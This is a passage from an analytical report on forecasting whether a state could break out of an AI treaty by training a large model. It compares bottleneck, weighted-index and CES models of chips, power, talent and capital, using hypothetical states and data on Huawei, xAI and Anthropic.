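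A weighted index also keeps any one indicator from deciding the result. In the 2024 version of the Stanford tool, no indicator could move a country's score by more than 4.6 points out of 100. In the Belfer index, the limit is 20 points. An analyst who mistakes 20,000 chips for 50,000 would raise Eastland's bottleneck score from 0.2 to 0.5, but its equally weighted score only from 0.70 to 0.775. (How much this protects a forecast depends on whether the errors in different inputs cancel out.)

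However, rankings can change even when scores are steady. Fattorini and colleagues caution that many countries below the top few have similar scores, so small changes in the weights can reorder them. Only about nine points separated third place from tenth in their ranking for 2023.

### Surplus that a project cannot use

The main objection to a weighted index is that a state can raise its score by adding resources that don't help the project. If Eastland doubled its electricity supply, its equally weighted score would rise from 0.70 to 0.95 and overtake Northland's, even though Eastland would still have chips for only a fifth of the work.

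A forecaster can easily fix part of this problem by capping every coverage ratio at 1.0, so that a state gets no credit for having more of an input than the project requires. Eastland's second set of power stations would then add nothing to its score. But even with the cap, plentiful inputs can offset a missing one. If Eastland lost all its chips, it would score (0 + 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.7)/4 = 0.65 and still rank above Southland, which has half of each required input, even though Eastland could not begin a training run.

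The same flaw could mislead inspectors. With equal weights and no cap, smuggling in 50,000 chips would add 0.125 to Eastland's score, and so would building enough power stations to supply half the project. An inspectorate that relied on the index would have no reason to look harder for the chips than for the power stations, even though the chips would let Eastland do more than three times as much of the training and the power stations would sit idle.

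Defenders of the published indices can reply that these indices were never meant to measure breakout. Vibrancy covers the activity and impact of AI across a whole country, including its universities, companies and laws. Rosenbach and colleagues want to measure technological power, which they treat as part of a nation's ability to pursue its interests. They present their results as a framework for comparing countries, not a conclusive ranking. Counting research that no single project will use makes sense for purposes like these. A country with many researchers and few chips may well have a large influence on AI through its papers, its graduates, or software that runs on other people's computers.

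This reply is fair to the two indices, and their designers' comments support it. Rosenbach and colleagues write that a country's total compute, or the compute in its large clusters, may be more useful for judging how close it is to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities across most tasks. They also say that limited computing power is holding India and Brazil back from using their strengths in talent and data. This is a bottleneck argument, even though their formula lets those strengths offset the shortage.

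The reply does not help a forecaster who wants to estimate breakout with a weighted sum. That forecaster has to show that a fixed amount of electricity, talent or money can replace each chip, however few chips are left. The Stanford and Belfer weights are not evidence of this, because they come from judgements about what makes a country strong in AI and, in Stanford's case, about which data are good enough to use.

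## Models between the two extremes

Electricity, talent and money might make up for some of a state's missing chips, with each further chip harder to replace than the last. A bottleneck model can't represent this because it allows no replacement, and a weighted index can't because it lets inputs replace each other only at a fixed rate. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, a standard formula in economics, can represent it and has both models as its extremes.

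### The CES function

Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced the formula to economics in a 1961 paper on how capital and labour replace each other. *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020), a history of that paper, treats the formula as one that several people discovered at about the same time. CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution". With coverage ratios r₁ to rₙ and weights that add up to 1, the formula is:

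score = (w₁r₁^ρ + w₂r₂^ρ + ... + wₙrₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

It raises each ratio to the power ρ (the Greek letter rho), takes a weighted average, and then reverses the power. The value of ρ can be anything up to 1, and it determines the elasticity of substitution:

σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

When ρ is 1, the powers make no difference and the formula is a weighted sum. When ρ is a large negative number, the formula comes close to the bottleneck model. At ρ = −10, for example, Eastland's chip ratio of 0.2 raised to the power −10 is about 9.8 million, while its other three ratios become 1, 2.9 and 35. The chip term dominates the average, and reversing the power gives a score of 0.23, just above Eastland's bottleneck score of 0.2.

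The formula doesn't work at ρ = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, but it has a limit there. For very small ρ, r^ρ is close to 1 + ρ ln r, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the score approaches:

score = r₁^w₁ × r₂^w₂ × ... × rₙ^wₙ

This is a Cobb-Douglas function. With equal weights it is the geometric mean, which for four inputs is the fourth root of their product. Eastland's four ratios multiply to 0.126, so their geometric mean is 0.60.

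The elasticity σ measures how strongly a company shifts between researchers and compute when their relative price changes. Suppose researchers' salaries double relative to the price of compute, and a company wants to do the same amount of research as cheaply as possible. If σ is 0.5, it will use about 1.41 times (2^0.5) as much compute per researcher. If σ is 2, it will use four times as much, and if σ is zero, it will change nothing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this relationship to estimate σ from AI companies' past spending.

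σ determines how much of another input a state short of chips needs to make up for each missing chip. Suppose the project requires 100,000 chips and 130 megawatts, and Eastland loses 100 of its 20,000 chips. With equal weights, another 0.13 megawatts would make up for the loss in a weighted sum. It would take about 0.65 megawatts at σ = 1 and more than 3 megawatts at σ = 0.5. In a bottleneck model, no amount of electricity would be enough.

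### Where Eastland and Southland change places

The table gives the three states' scores with equal weights, from perfect substitution at the top to none at the bottom.

| σ | ρ | Northland | Eastland | Southland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.57 | −0.75 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
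| 0.25 | −3 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Minus infinity | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Southland always scores 0.50 because its ratios are all equal, and Northland always ranks first. Eastland and Southland swap ranks at σ of about 0.57. The two original models therefore disagree about these states because they use different values of σ, which researchers can try to measure.

A project cannot train a model without chips, so a state with no chips should score zero. The formula gives that result only when σ is 1 or below. At σ = 2, for example, Eastland would score 0.48 without any chips. An analyst who uses this formula for all four inputs should therefore keep σ between 0 and 1. The crossover falls inside that range, so the analyst still needs to know more about σ before ranking the two states.

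The choice also matters for inspectors. The weighted index gave Eastland equal credit for 50,000 smuggled chips and for enough power stations to supply half the project. At σ = 1, the chips would add 0.22 to its score and the power stations 0.06. At σ = 0.5, they would add 0.34 and 0.02. Even an inspectorate that took a fairly generous view of substitution would watch Eastland's chips much more closely than its power stations.

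The crossover also depends on the weights. If chips have a weight of 0.4 and the other inputs 0.2 each, the crossover rises to about 1.2, and Southland comes out ahead at every elasticity in the plausible range. An analyst who reports an estimate of σ should therefore also report the weights and how changing them moves the crossover.

Measuring σ accurately enough will be difficult. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on substitution between researchers and experimental compute inconclusive. It suggests that AI companies could measure this substitution by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each. An easier option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

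The cheaper option, asking managers what would happen if they doubled their researchers, would make it hard to tell values of σ apart. If researchers and compute have equal weights and a company starts with balanced amounts of them, doubling its researchers would raise research output by 41 percent at σ = 1 and 33 percent at σ = 0.5. Few managers could guess precisely enough to distinguish the two. Asking about a severe shortage would be better, since cutting compute by nine tenths would reduce output to 32 percent of its original level at σ = 1 and 18 percent at σ = 0.5. A severe shortage is also closer to Eastland's position.

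### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) faced a similar choice with its Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, education and income into one score for each country. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of three normalised scores. It then became their geometric mean, the cube root of their product (Anand, 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). In CES terms, σ went from infinity to 1.

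In its *Human Development Report* for that year, UNDP explained that the old formula treated the three dimensions as perfect substitutes. Under the new formula, poor performance in any dimension would directly affect the index, so it would reflect how well rounded a country's development was. UNDP also argued that health, education and income all matter but are hard to compare, and that the geometric mean accounts for their differences better than a simple average.

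The economist Martin Ravallion objected to the trade-offs the change introduced. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated how much extra income would keep a country's score the same if its life expectancy fell by a year. The amount was $0.51 per person in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. Under the new index, a policy that cut Zimbabwe's life expectancy by a year but raised its average income by 52 cents a year would raise the country's score. The highest valuation of a year of life was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was 460 times that in the poorest.

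This happens because the geometric mean puts a high value on whatever a country has least of, which is also what makes it attractive. Zimbabwe's income was so low that its income score was close to zero, so a small increase in income raised the index a great deal, and the index valued an extra year of life at very little income. Ravallion found that the switch lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

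Ravallion also objected to the geometric mean's effect on countries' scores. A geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the gap grows as the numbers become more uneven. In NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), an exchange with a UNDP official, he pointed out that the switch greatly lowered the scores of countries that already scored low, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The ranking of countries hardly changed, however. Countries where people live longer usually have more schooling and higher incomes too, so few have a profile as uneven as Eastland's.

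A formula with better trade-offs can still produce worse rankings. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* compares the HDI with a family of indices that includes Ravallion's proposed replacement. The alternatives have more sensible trade-offs but rank countries less sensibly than the HDI does. A forecaster choosing a breakout formula should check both its rankings and the trade-offs it implies between inputs, particularly for states with almost none of an input.

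That check is easier for breakout than for human development. People can reasonably disagree about how much income should offset a year of life, because the answer depends on their values. But how much electricity or talent can offset a missing chip is an engineering question, so a formula's estimate can be right or wrong.

The ranking under a geometric mean stays the same if an analyst has misjudged how many chips the project needs, because correcting the error multiplies every state's chip ratio by the same factor. At other elasticities, the ranking can change. Suppose the project needs only half as many chips as planned, so that Eastland's chip ratio rises to 0.4 and Southland's to 1.0. At σ = 0.5, Eastland now scores 0.66 and Southland 0.57, which reverses their order. The geometric mean is therefore convenient when nobody knows the project's requirements well, but this isn't evidence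 that σ is 1.

### Grouping the inputs

With four inputs, the CES formula applies the same elasticity of substitution to every pair. If it treats electricity as a poor substitute for chips, it must treat researchers as an equally poor one. There is little reason to expect the two to be equal, because a chip does nothing without power, while a good researcher may find a way to get the same result with fewer chips.

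A nested function combines the inputs in stages, each with its own elasticity of substitution. An inner formula combines one group of inputs into a bundle, and an outer formula combines the bundle with the remaining inputs. Substitution can therefore be low within the group and higher between the bundle and the other inputs.

Whitfill and Wu use a nested model to study research by AI systems. The inner stage adds human researchers to AI systems that can do the same work, so the two are perfect substitutes. The outer stage combines this total labour with research compute using a CES function. Cunningham and colleagues put human researchers, AI labour and experimental compute into a single measure of research effort, which drives improvements in algorithms. They do not specify a formula for combining the three, because they think nobody yet understands well enough how human and AI researchers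 differ.

For a breakout estimate, a reasonable nest puts chips and power in the inner stage with no substitution between them. The result is the amount of compute that the state can actually run:

running compute = min(chips, power)

The outer stage combines running compute with talent. Capital can be left out here because it overlaps with chips and power. With equal weights and an outer σ of 1, the score is the square root of the product of running compute and talent.

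| State | Running compute | Talent | Score at outer σ = 0.5 | Score at outer σ = 1 | Score at infinite outer σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Southland | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eastland | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Eastland does much worse than it did in the single-stage formula, because its surplus electricity no longer helps. It now needs an outer elasticity of about 2.5 to match Southland, compared with 0.57 before. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity between researchers and compute are just above 2.5 and close to zero.

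Like the single-stage formula, this nest wrongly gives a positive score to a state with no chips at any outer elasticity above 1. An estimate of 2.5 might describe how researchers and compute substitute for each other in an established laboratory, but it can't hold down to zero compute. A forecaster could add a minimum amount of running compute, below which the score is zero however many researchers the state has.

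The order of the stages also affects the score. Suppose the inner stage combined chips with talent, at an elasticity of 1, and the outer stage took the minimum of that bundle and power. Northland would score 0.60 instead of 0.69, because its researchers could no longer make up for its shortage of electricity. That order makes sense if researchers can save chips but not power. However, a better algorithm usually saves both by reducing the number of calculations, which favours grouping chips with power first.

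### From many producers to one training run

A country can substitute one input for another even if none of its producers can. Suppose a town has two kinds of bakery. A traditional bakery needs three workers and one oven to make a batch of bread, and an automated one needs one worker and three ovens. With four workers and four ovens, the town can run one of each and make two batches. If it loses two ovens and gains two workers, it can run two traditional bakeries and still make two batches.

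Over this range, the town's output is the number of workers plus the number of ovens, divided by four. This is a weighted sum, even though neither bakery can replace an oven with a worker. The formula does not hold outside the range. With seven workers and one oven, for example, the shortage of ovens limits the town to one traditional bakery.

Chambers and Toda (2023) prove a general version of this result in *Linearity, Geometry, and Substitution in Aggregate Production*. If producers can grow or shrink without changing their proportions, and inputs can move freely between them, total output can follow a weighted sum of inputs over a range of input mixes. As the mix changes, so does the amount each producer makes.

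In 1955, the economist Hendrik Houthakker found a related result, which Jones (2004) explains in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*. Houthakker imagined many producers, each with limited capacity and fixed input proportions. The amounts of input they need follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few producers are far more efficient than the rest. Total output is then a Cobb-Douglas function of total inputs, so the economy has an elasticity of 1 even though each producer has an elasticity of zero. Because each producer's capacity is limited, growth means using less efficient producers, so doubling all inputs less than doubles output.

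The result depends heavily on that distribution. *Inverse problems in models of resource distribution* (2017) calls the required distribution a "horn of plenty" because some producers must be able to make output from almost no inputs. Other distributions give other functions, including some CES functions with different elasticities. Many varied producers are therefore not enough to establish that a country's elasticity is 1.

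*Differences and Connections Between Individual (Leontief Type) Activities and Aggregate (Cobb-Douglas Type) Results* (Posada, 2025) argues for a Cobb-Douglas function using a simulation of 50 establishments that each use capital and labour in fixed proportions. Three of the four scenarios have the same total capital and labour, but output ranges from 4,879 to 5,519 because the scenarios differ in how efficient the establishments are and how the inputs are divided among them. A forecaster who knows only a country's total chips and engineers could misjudge its output for similar reasons.

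A large training run does not meet the conditions for these results. Chambers and Toda assume independent producers whose outputs add up, as the bread from separate bakeries does. Ten models that each use a tenth of the compute do not add up to one model that uses all of it. The chips in a training run also work on the same model, so the state can't divide them into separate producers with different proportions of inputs.

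The results fit the experiments before the final run better than the run itself. A laboratory may run hundreds of these experiments, some that use a lot of compute and others that mostly need careful thought, and it can favour the second kind when chips are scarce. The experiments' findings add up only roughly, because two teams may discover the same thing. But preparation can take most of a project's compute, so some substitution at that stage could shorten a breakout even if the final run allows none.

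Jones offers another reason to expect substitution that can apply to a single project. In his model, one producer chooses among many techniques, each of which uses inputs in fixed proportions. If the techniques follow Pareto distributions, the best available output is, on average, a Cobb-Douglas function of the inputs. For a training run, the techniques would be different designs for the model and its training.

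In a simplified version, the output of each design is min(b × chips, a × talent), where b measures how much the design gets from each chip and a how much it gets from each researcher. Designs that get more from each chip get less from each researcher, with a × b = 1. The state gets the most output from the design where b × chips = a × talent, because neither input is left partly unused. Output is then the square root of chips × talent, which is their geometric mean. For Eastland, with ratios of 0.2 for chips and 0.9 for talent, the best design gets 2.1 times as much from each chip and a little under half as much from each researcher. Its output is 0.42, the same as in the nest at an outer σ of 1.

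This assumes that a suitable design exists for every mix of inputs. If Eastland had only the standard design, with a and b both equal to 1, its output would be 0.2. Adding a design that got 1.5 times as much from each chip and two thirds as much from each researcher would raise its output to 0.3. In Jones's model, the number of available techniques depends on the amount of past research, and a simulation with an average of 500 techniques comes close to the Cobb-Douglas result. A state that breaks out with two or three tested designs would be much less able to substitute one input for the other.

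A state could develop more designs during the breakout, but that takes time. Posada argues that producers with fixed proportions change them gradually, because they first have to gather information and plan a project. A car company, for instance, may find it easiest to wait and redesign its next factory. A state that had already done this work could therefore start a breakout with a higher elasticity than a state that had the same chips, power and engineers but had only copied the methods of chip-rich companies.

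## Can money and electricity make up for missing chips?

The nested formula takes the minimum of chips and power, which is close to how the hardware works for chips that a state already owns. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, so electricity beyond what the chips and their supporting equipment can use adds no computing capacity.

Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, use the same minimum to measure how much AI a whole country can run:

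national AI output = intelligence per watt × min(power available, power the chips can draw)

Dunnmon and colleagues call a country compute-bound if it has more power than its chips can draw, and energy-bound if its chips could draw more power than it has. They discuss answering users' queries rather than training, but a training cluster has the same physical limit.

Intelligence per watt captures the trade-off between chips and electricity. A chip that does half as many calculations per joule needs twice the power for the same work, so a state that cannot get the best chips can run more of the worse ones and use more electricity. A state can also use extra chips to make up for a shortage of power. Dunnmon and colleagues note that chips can do more with each watt if they run cooler and slower, so a state with spare chips and too little power could run all of them below full speed.

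### Weaker chips and more power at Horinger

The Chinese company Huawei, which designs the Ascend series of AI chips, has made this trade at a data centre in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of IT power, which covers the computing equipment but not cooling. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

American sites need less electricity. xAI built its first data centre in Memphis in about four months in 2024. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) counts 100,000 chips there, which were H100s, and *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives the site's power as 140 megawatts. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's whole fleet in 2025 provide a more recent comparison.

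| Site or fleet | H100-equivalents | Power (MW) | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fleet, 2025 | 1,700,000 | 1,900 | 1.1 |
| xAI, Memphis, 2024 | 100,000 | 140 | 1.4 |
| Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 | 2.1 |
| Horinger's Building 6, expected 2028 | 37,000 | 135 | 3.6 |

Horinger therefore needs nearly twice as much power as OpenAI for the same nominal capacity. The real gap is probably wider, because OpenAI's figure appears to include cooling and Horinger's does not. The chips themselves differ by a similar factor. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists Huawei's Ascend 910C as performing about half as many calculations per joule as Nvidia's B200.

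Building 6 looks worse than the rest of Horinger even though it will use newer chips. The conversion to H100-equivalents may be part of the reason. The 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI rates it by its 16-bit speed, which makes it look better relative to the newer Ascend 950. For a developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic, the 910Cs at Horinger could provide only half their nominal capacity.

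The extra electricity is cheap compared with the chips. An additional kilowatt used all year comes to 8.76 megawatt-hours, which would cost between $800 and $1,450 at the American prices that Rabobank gives. Horinger cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $50,000 for the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle. The larger penalty is therefore the capital cost, which is almost 60 percent higher per H100-equivalent.

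Horinger has about 12 percent of New Carlisle's capacity but is still large enough to matter for a breakout. If Huawei's software kept the chips as busy as xAI's did, Horinger would need a little over four months to supply the 246 million H100-hours used to train Grok 4.

Eastland could benefit from the same trade. Its 20,000 H100-equivalents use only 26 of its 130 megawatts. The remaining 104 megawatts could run Ascend 910Cs equal to roughly another 50,000 H100s, at 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which would raise Eastland's chip coverage from 0.2 to 0.7. But Eastland would first have to obtain about 65,000 of these chips, because electricity can only offset their inefficiency.

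Having more chips also makes up for lower quality only if the chips can work together. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips at high speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and its next system will link 8,192. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection at that size, so performance depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. That software is immature. When DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

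### The inputs inside a chip

A count of AI chips leaves out the inputs needed to make them. Each chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the dies from sitting idle. Manufacturers then join these parts in one package. A shortage of logic dies, HBM or packaging capacity limits the number of finished chips.

HBM is currently the limit for Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, only 240,000 of them with HBM made in China. The table shows where the memory for the rest comes from. Its last column counts an Ascend 950 as half an H100 and a 910C as about three quarters.

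| Source of memory | Chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ordinary memory with lower bandwidth | 750,000 | 380,000 |

The total is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000. A bottleneck model based only on China's HBM factories would have predicted 120,000, about a seventh as much. Half of the difference comes from stockpiles and smuggling, which gave Huawei more of the binding input. The other half comes from substitution, because Huawei redesigned a chip to use memory it could get more easily.

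Both solutions have limits. Chinese firms built up the stockpile before American export controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. The chip with ordinary memory has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage in which a finished model processes a user's prompt, because low bandwidth matters less there. The chip's rating in H100-equivalents overstates its usefulness for work that moves more data.

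Epoch AI expects the constraint to start shifting by 2028. It compares Nvidia with a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM and splits the gap in output into two factors.

| | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. By 2028, the lower performance of each Huawei chip will therefore explain much more of the gap than it does now, though memory will still explain slightly more. The two factors multiply, so improving either would raise Huawei's output, and chip performance will not be the binding input.

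More memory would still greatly increase Huawei's output in 2028. In one of Epoch AI's scenarios, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as China supplies to it that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Its output rises in proportion to its total memory, from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, and even with that much memory Huawei would produce only 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

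Huawei could instead put more logic beside each gigabyte of memory, but the factories of SMIC, the Chinese company that makes its logic dies, might then become the bottleneck. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of SMIC's dies are usable at the relevant level of technology, compared with 90 percent at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei cannot easily get around this limit by enlarging them. It made the dies in the Ascend 950 about 40 percent smaller than those in the 910C, probably to get more working ones.

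*The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, argues that if China develops its own AI chips, such workarounds will weaken export controls from "hard stops" into "cost taxes". Horinger fits this description, since Huawei got its capacity by paying more. Huawei's total production fits less well. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 25 times as many as Huawei, and Huawei cannot close that gap by paying more.

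Whether a chip shortage acts like a tax or a hard stop depends on the size of the project. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are far too few to match the American industry, but almost nine times what the example project needs. A government that took a few months of that output for one training run would face something like a tax, while one with no chip industry and no willing supplier would face a hard stop.

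### The dispute over American power

CSIS also argues, in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, that electricity rather than chips is now the tightest limit on how fast the United States can add compute. Data centres in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market for them, can wait up to seven years for power. The largest cloud companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already own. China seems to be short of chips rather than power. After touring its AI hubs, the technology analyst Rui Ma reported that people there treated energy as a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025).

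Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI, thinks that American electricity supply will probably keep up with demand. Generation has barely grown for decades, but demand has barely grown either, and electricity prices have stayed roughly flat. Energy also costs little compared with AI hardware, so a company that can pay for chips can probably pay to power them. Data centres could also free 76 gigawatts on the existing grid by partly shutting down at peak times, which would cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, though Ostrovsky concedes that they would already be doing this if it were easy.

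The two positions are partly about different things, since CSIS's strongest evidence concerns how long it takes to get electricity from the grid, and Ostrovsky's argument is about what a rich customer can do instead of waiting. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) takes a position between them, arguing that America has enough electricity and that the problem is connecting to it. The median wait for a power plant to connect to the grid rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023. xAI's Memphis site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines next to it.

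CSIS cites the same site as proof that developers value speed above price, since xAI's rented generators cost far more to run than a large power plant. That is good evidence that grid power is scarce. It also supports Ostrovsky's argument, because xAI got its electricity quickly.

### Power plants beside the data centre

Whether other developers can do the same depends on the cost of generators and how soon they arrive. Pandey and colleagues give these figures for the main types in late 2025:

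| Generator | Cost per kilowatt | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine (an adapted jet engine) | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months |
| Industrial gas turbine | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| Reciprocating engine (like a very large car engine) | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |

Wait times vary more for other equipment. Rabobank gives 90 days for fuel cells and three to seven years for the largest turbines. Truck-mounted turbines and engines can be running within weeks if a developer finds some to rent, which is how xAI avoided the queue.

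*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that a complete power plant for a data centre with no grid connection costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, which is more than the generators alone. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information, so the plant adds about a tenth. Its electricity costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, against $90 to $95 for the alternatives from the grid. But power makes up only 10 to 15 percent of the total cost of owning a data centre, according to Rabobank, so a price two thirds higher would add at most about 10 percent to the total.

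Developers accept expensive power because delay costs them much more. Pandey and colleagues estimated that an AI data centre could earn $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt each year, so opening a 400-megawatt site six months early would bring in more than $2 billion in revenue. A government in breakout would also have reasons to hurry, though revenue would not be one of them.

Money has not yet solved the power problem on a large scale. Holbrook and colleagues count firm orders for 75 gigawatts of on-site generation for AI, but expect only about 3 gigawatts of American data centre capacity to run on it by the end of 2026. Projects can fail for lack of finance, permits, fuel, equipment or workers, or because power is hard to keep stable at a site without a grid connection. Even so, on-site power usually arrives sooner than a grid connection. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues expect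 the grid's spare capacity to run out by 2027 (*US Grid Constraints*, 2026). They find that developers ask for on-site plants to start in 2027 or 2028, while promised grid connections slip towards 2030.

A breakout project needs much less power than the whole American industry, so its shortage is easier to solve. Northland has 60% of the 130 megawatts it needs, which leaves it 52 short. One large aeroderivative turbine produces about 57 megawatts, enough to fill the gap. At $5 million per megawatt, a 52-megawatt plant would cost about $260 million. Northland's government could also overrule the permitting authorities, or take the electricity from a factory that has a suitable connection.

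The main difficulty would be getting a supplier to sell the turbine. A few companies, such as GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power, dominate the market for large turbines, and their governments might stop them from selling to a state that had just broken a treaty. Northland could avoid this by buying the turbine before the breakout. Buying ahead would be harder for a project that needed several gigawatts. Generating two gigawatts with 5-megawatt engines would take about 500 engines, including spares, and inspectors could hardly overlook an order of that size.

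### When money is a separate input

Most of a project's money is spent on chips and power, so capital is a separate constraint only if these are available for a state to buy but it cannot afford them.

AI companies can borrow to invest more than their revenue would cover. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, of which about $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and $15.2 billion for data centres at five sites.

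In the chip deal, a company created for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, a supplier that benefits from the sale, has promised to cover much of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent $24 billion at 5.75 percent with this protection and $4.5 billion at 8.5 percent without it. The unprotected investors are also repaid later, so Broadcom's support accounts for at most 2.75 percentage points of the interest rate. Anthropic could therefore borrow on its own credit, but at a higher rate.

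The lenders pay out the loan in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the pace of spending depends on deliveries. Epoch AI identifies large power connections, permits and equipment as the scarce inputs for data centres, and Anthropic gets them faster by working with several developers who already have them. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

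The Information presents the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites a projection that data centres will need nearly $7 trillion of investment by 2030. The industry could struggle to raise that much even if its leading companies found lenders easily, and a smaller company without a partner like Broadcom would pay more. Neither difficulty is strong evidence that capital would limit a single project the size of Grok 4's training run.

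A state in breakout could not copy Anthropic's arrangement. Its lenders rely on years of lease payments and can have the equipment sold if the payments stop. They could not repossess chips from a government that had broken a treaty, and that government's foreign suppliers would be unlikely to guarantee its debts. But a government can tax, borrow from its own banks or seize a private data centre. At New Carlisle's cost per unit, a new site for 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $5 billion, which many governments could pay without borrowing.

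A forecaster should treat capital as a budget instead of giving it a coverage ratio, as for chips and power. The forecaster can then price each shortage, ask whether anyone would sell, and check whether the state can pay. Northland lacks 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $500 million, and 52 megawatts, which would cost about $260 million. With only $200 million, it should buy only power, because 39 megawatts would raise its running compute from 0.6 to 0.9. Eastland would need about $4 billion for its missing 80,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's prices. If it had to use chips like Huawei's, it would need about $6.3 billion, and another 64 megawatts to run them all.

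### Prices and limits

| Shortage | Possible substitute | Approximate price | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient chips | Weaker chips and more power | 60 percent more capital and up to twice the power | Supply of weaker chips, networking and software |
| High-bandwidth memory | Ordinary memory | Half the memory bandwidth | Suits only some kinds of work |
| Grid power | On-site generation | About a tenth of the site's cost | Delivery times, especially for gigawatts |
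| Power | More efficient chips, or more chips running slowly | Extra chips for the same work | Supply of chips |
| Chips or power | Money | The market price or more | A willing seller |

A shortage of power is therefore much easier to fix than a shortage of chips. The inner stage of the nested formula, min(chips, power), treats both shortages the same way. So does a CES function with equal weights, which gives the same score if the two coverage ratios are swapped. The minimum is still the right formula for what a state can run on a given day. But for a project of around a hundred megawatts, the forecaster should first add the power the state could buy or divert in time, and add chips only where the state has a factory, a stockpile or a supplier that would keep selling.

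## Can researchers, or AI itself, make up for missing chips?

A state that cannot get more chips can try to reduce its need for them through research into better algorithms, which reach the same capability with less computation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Estimates of the annual improvement vary widely. They cite one in which the compute needed for pretraining, the basic stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, falls by a factor of three each year. Another estimate, which covers the whole development process, is a factor of ten. Eastland's 20,000 chips would do the work of 100,000 after about 18 months at the first rate, or about eight months at the second.

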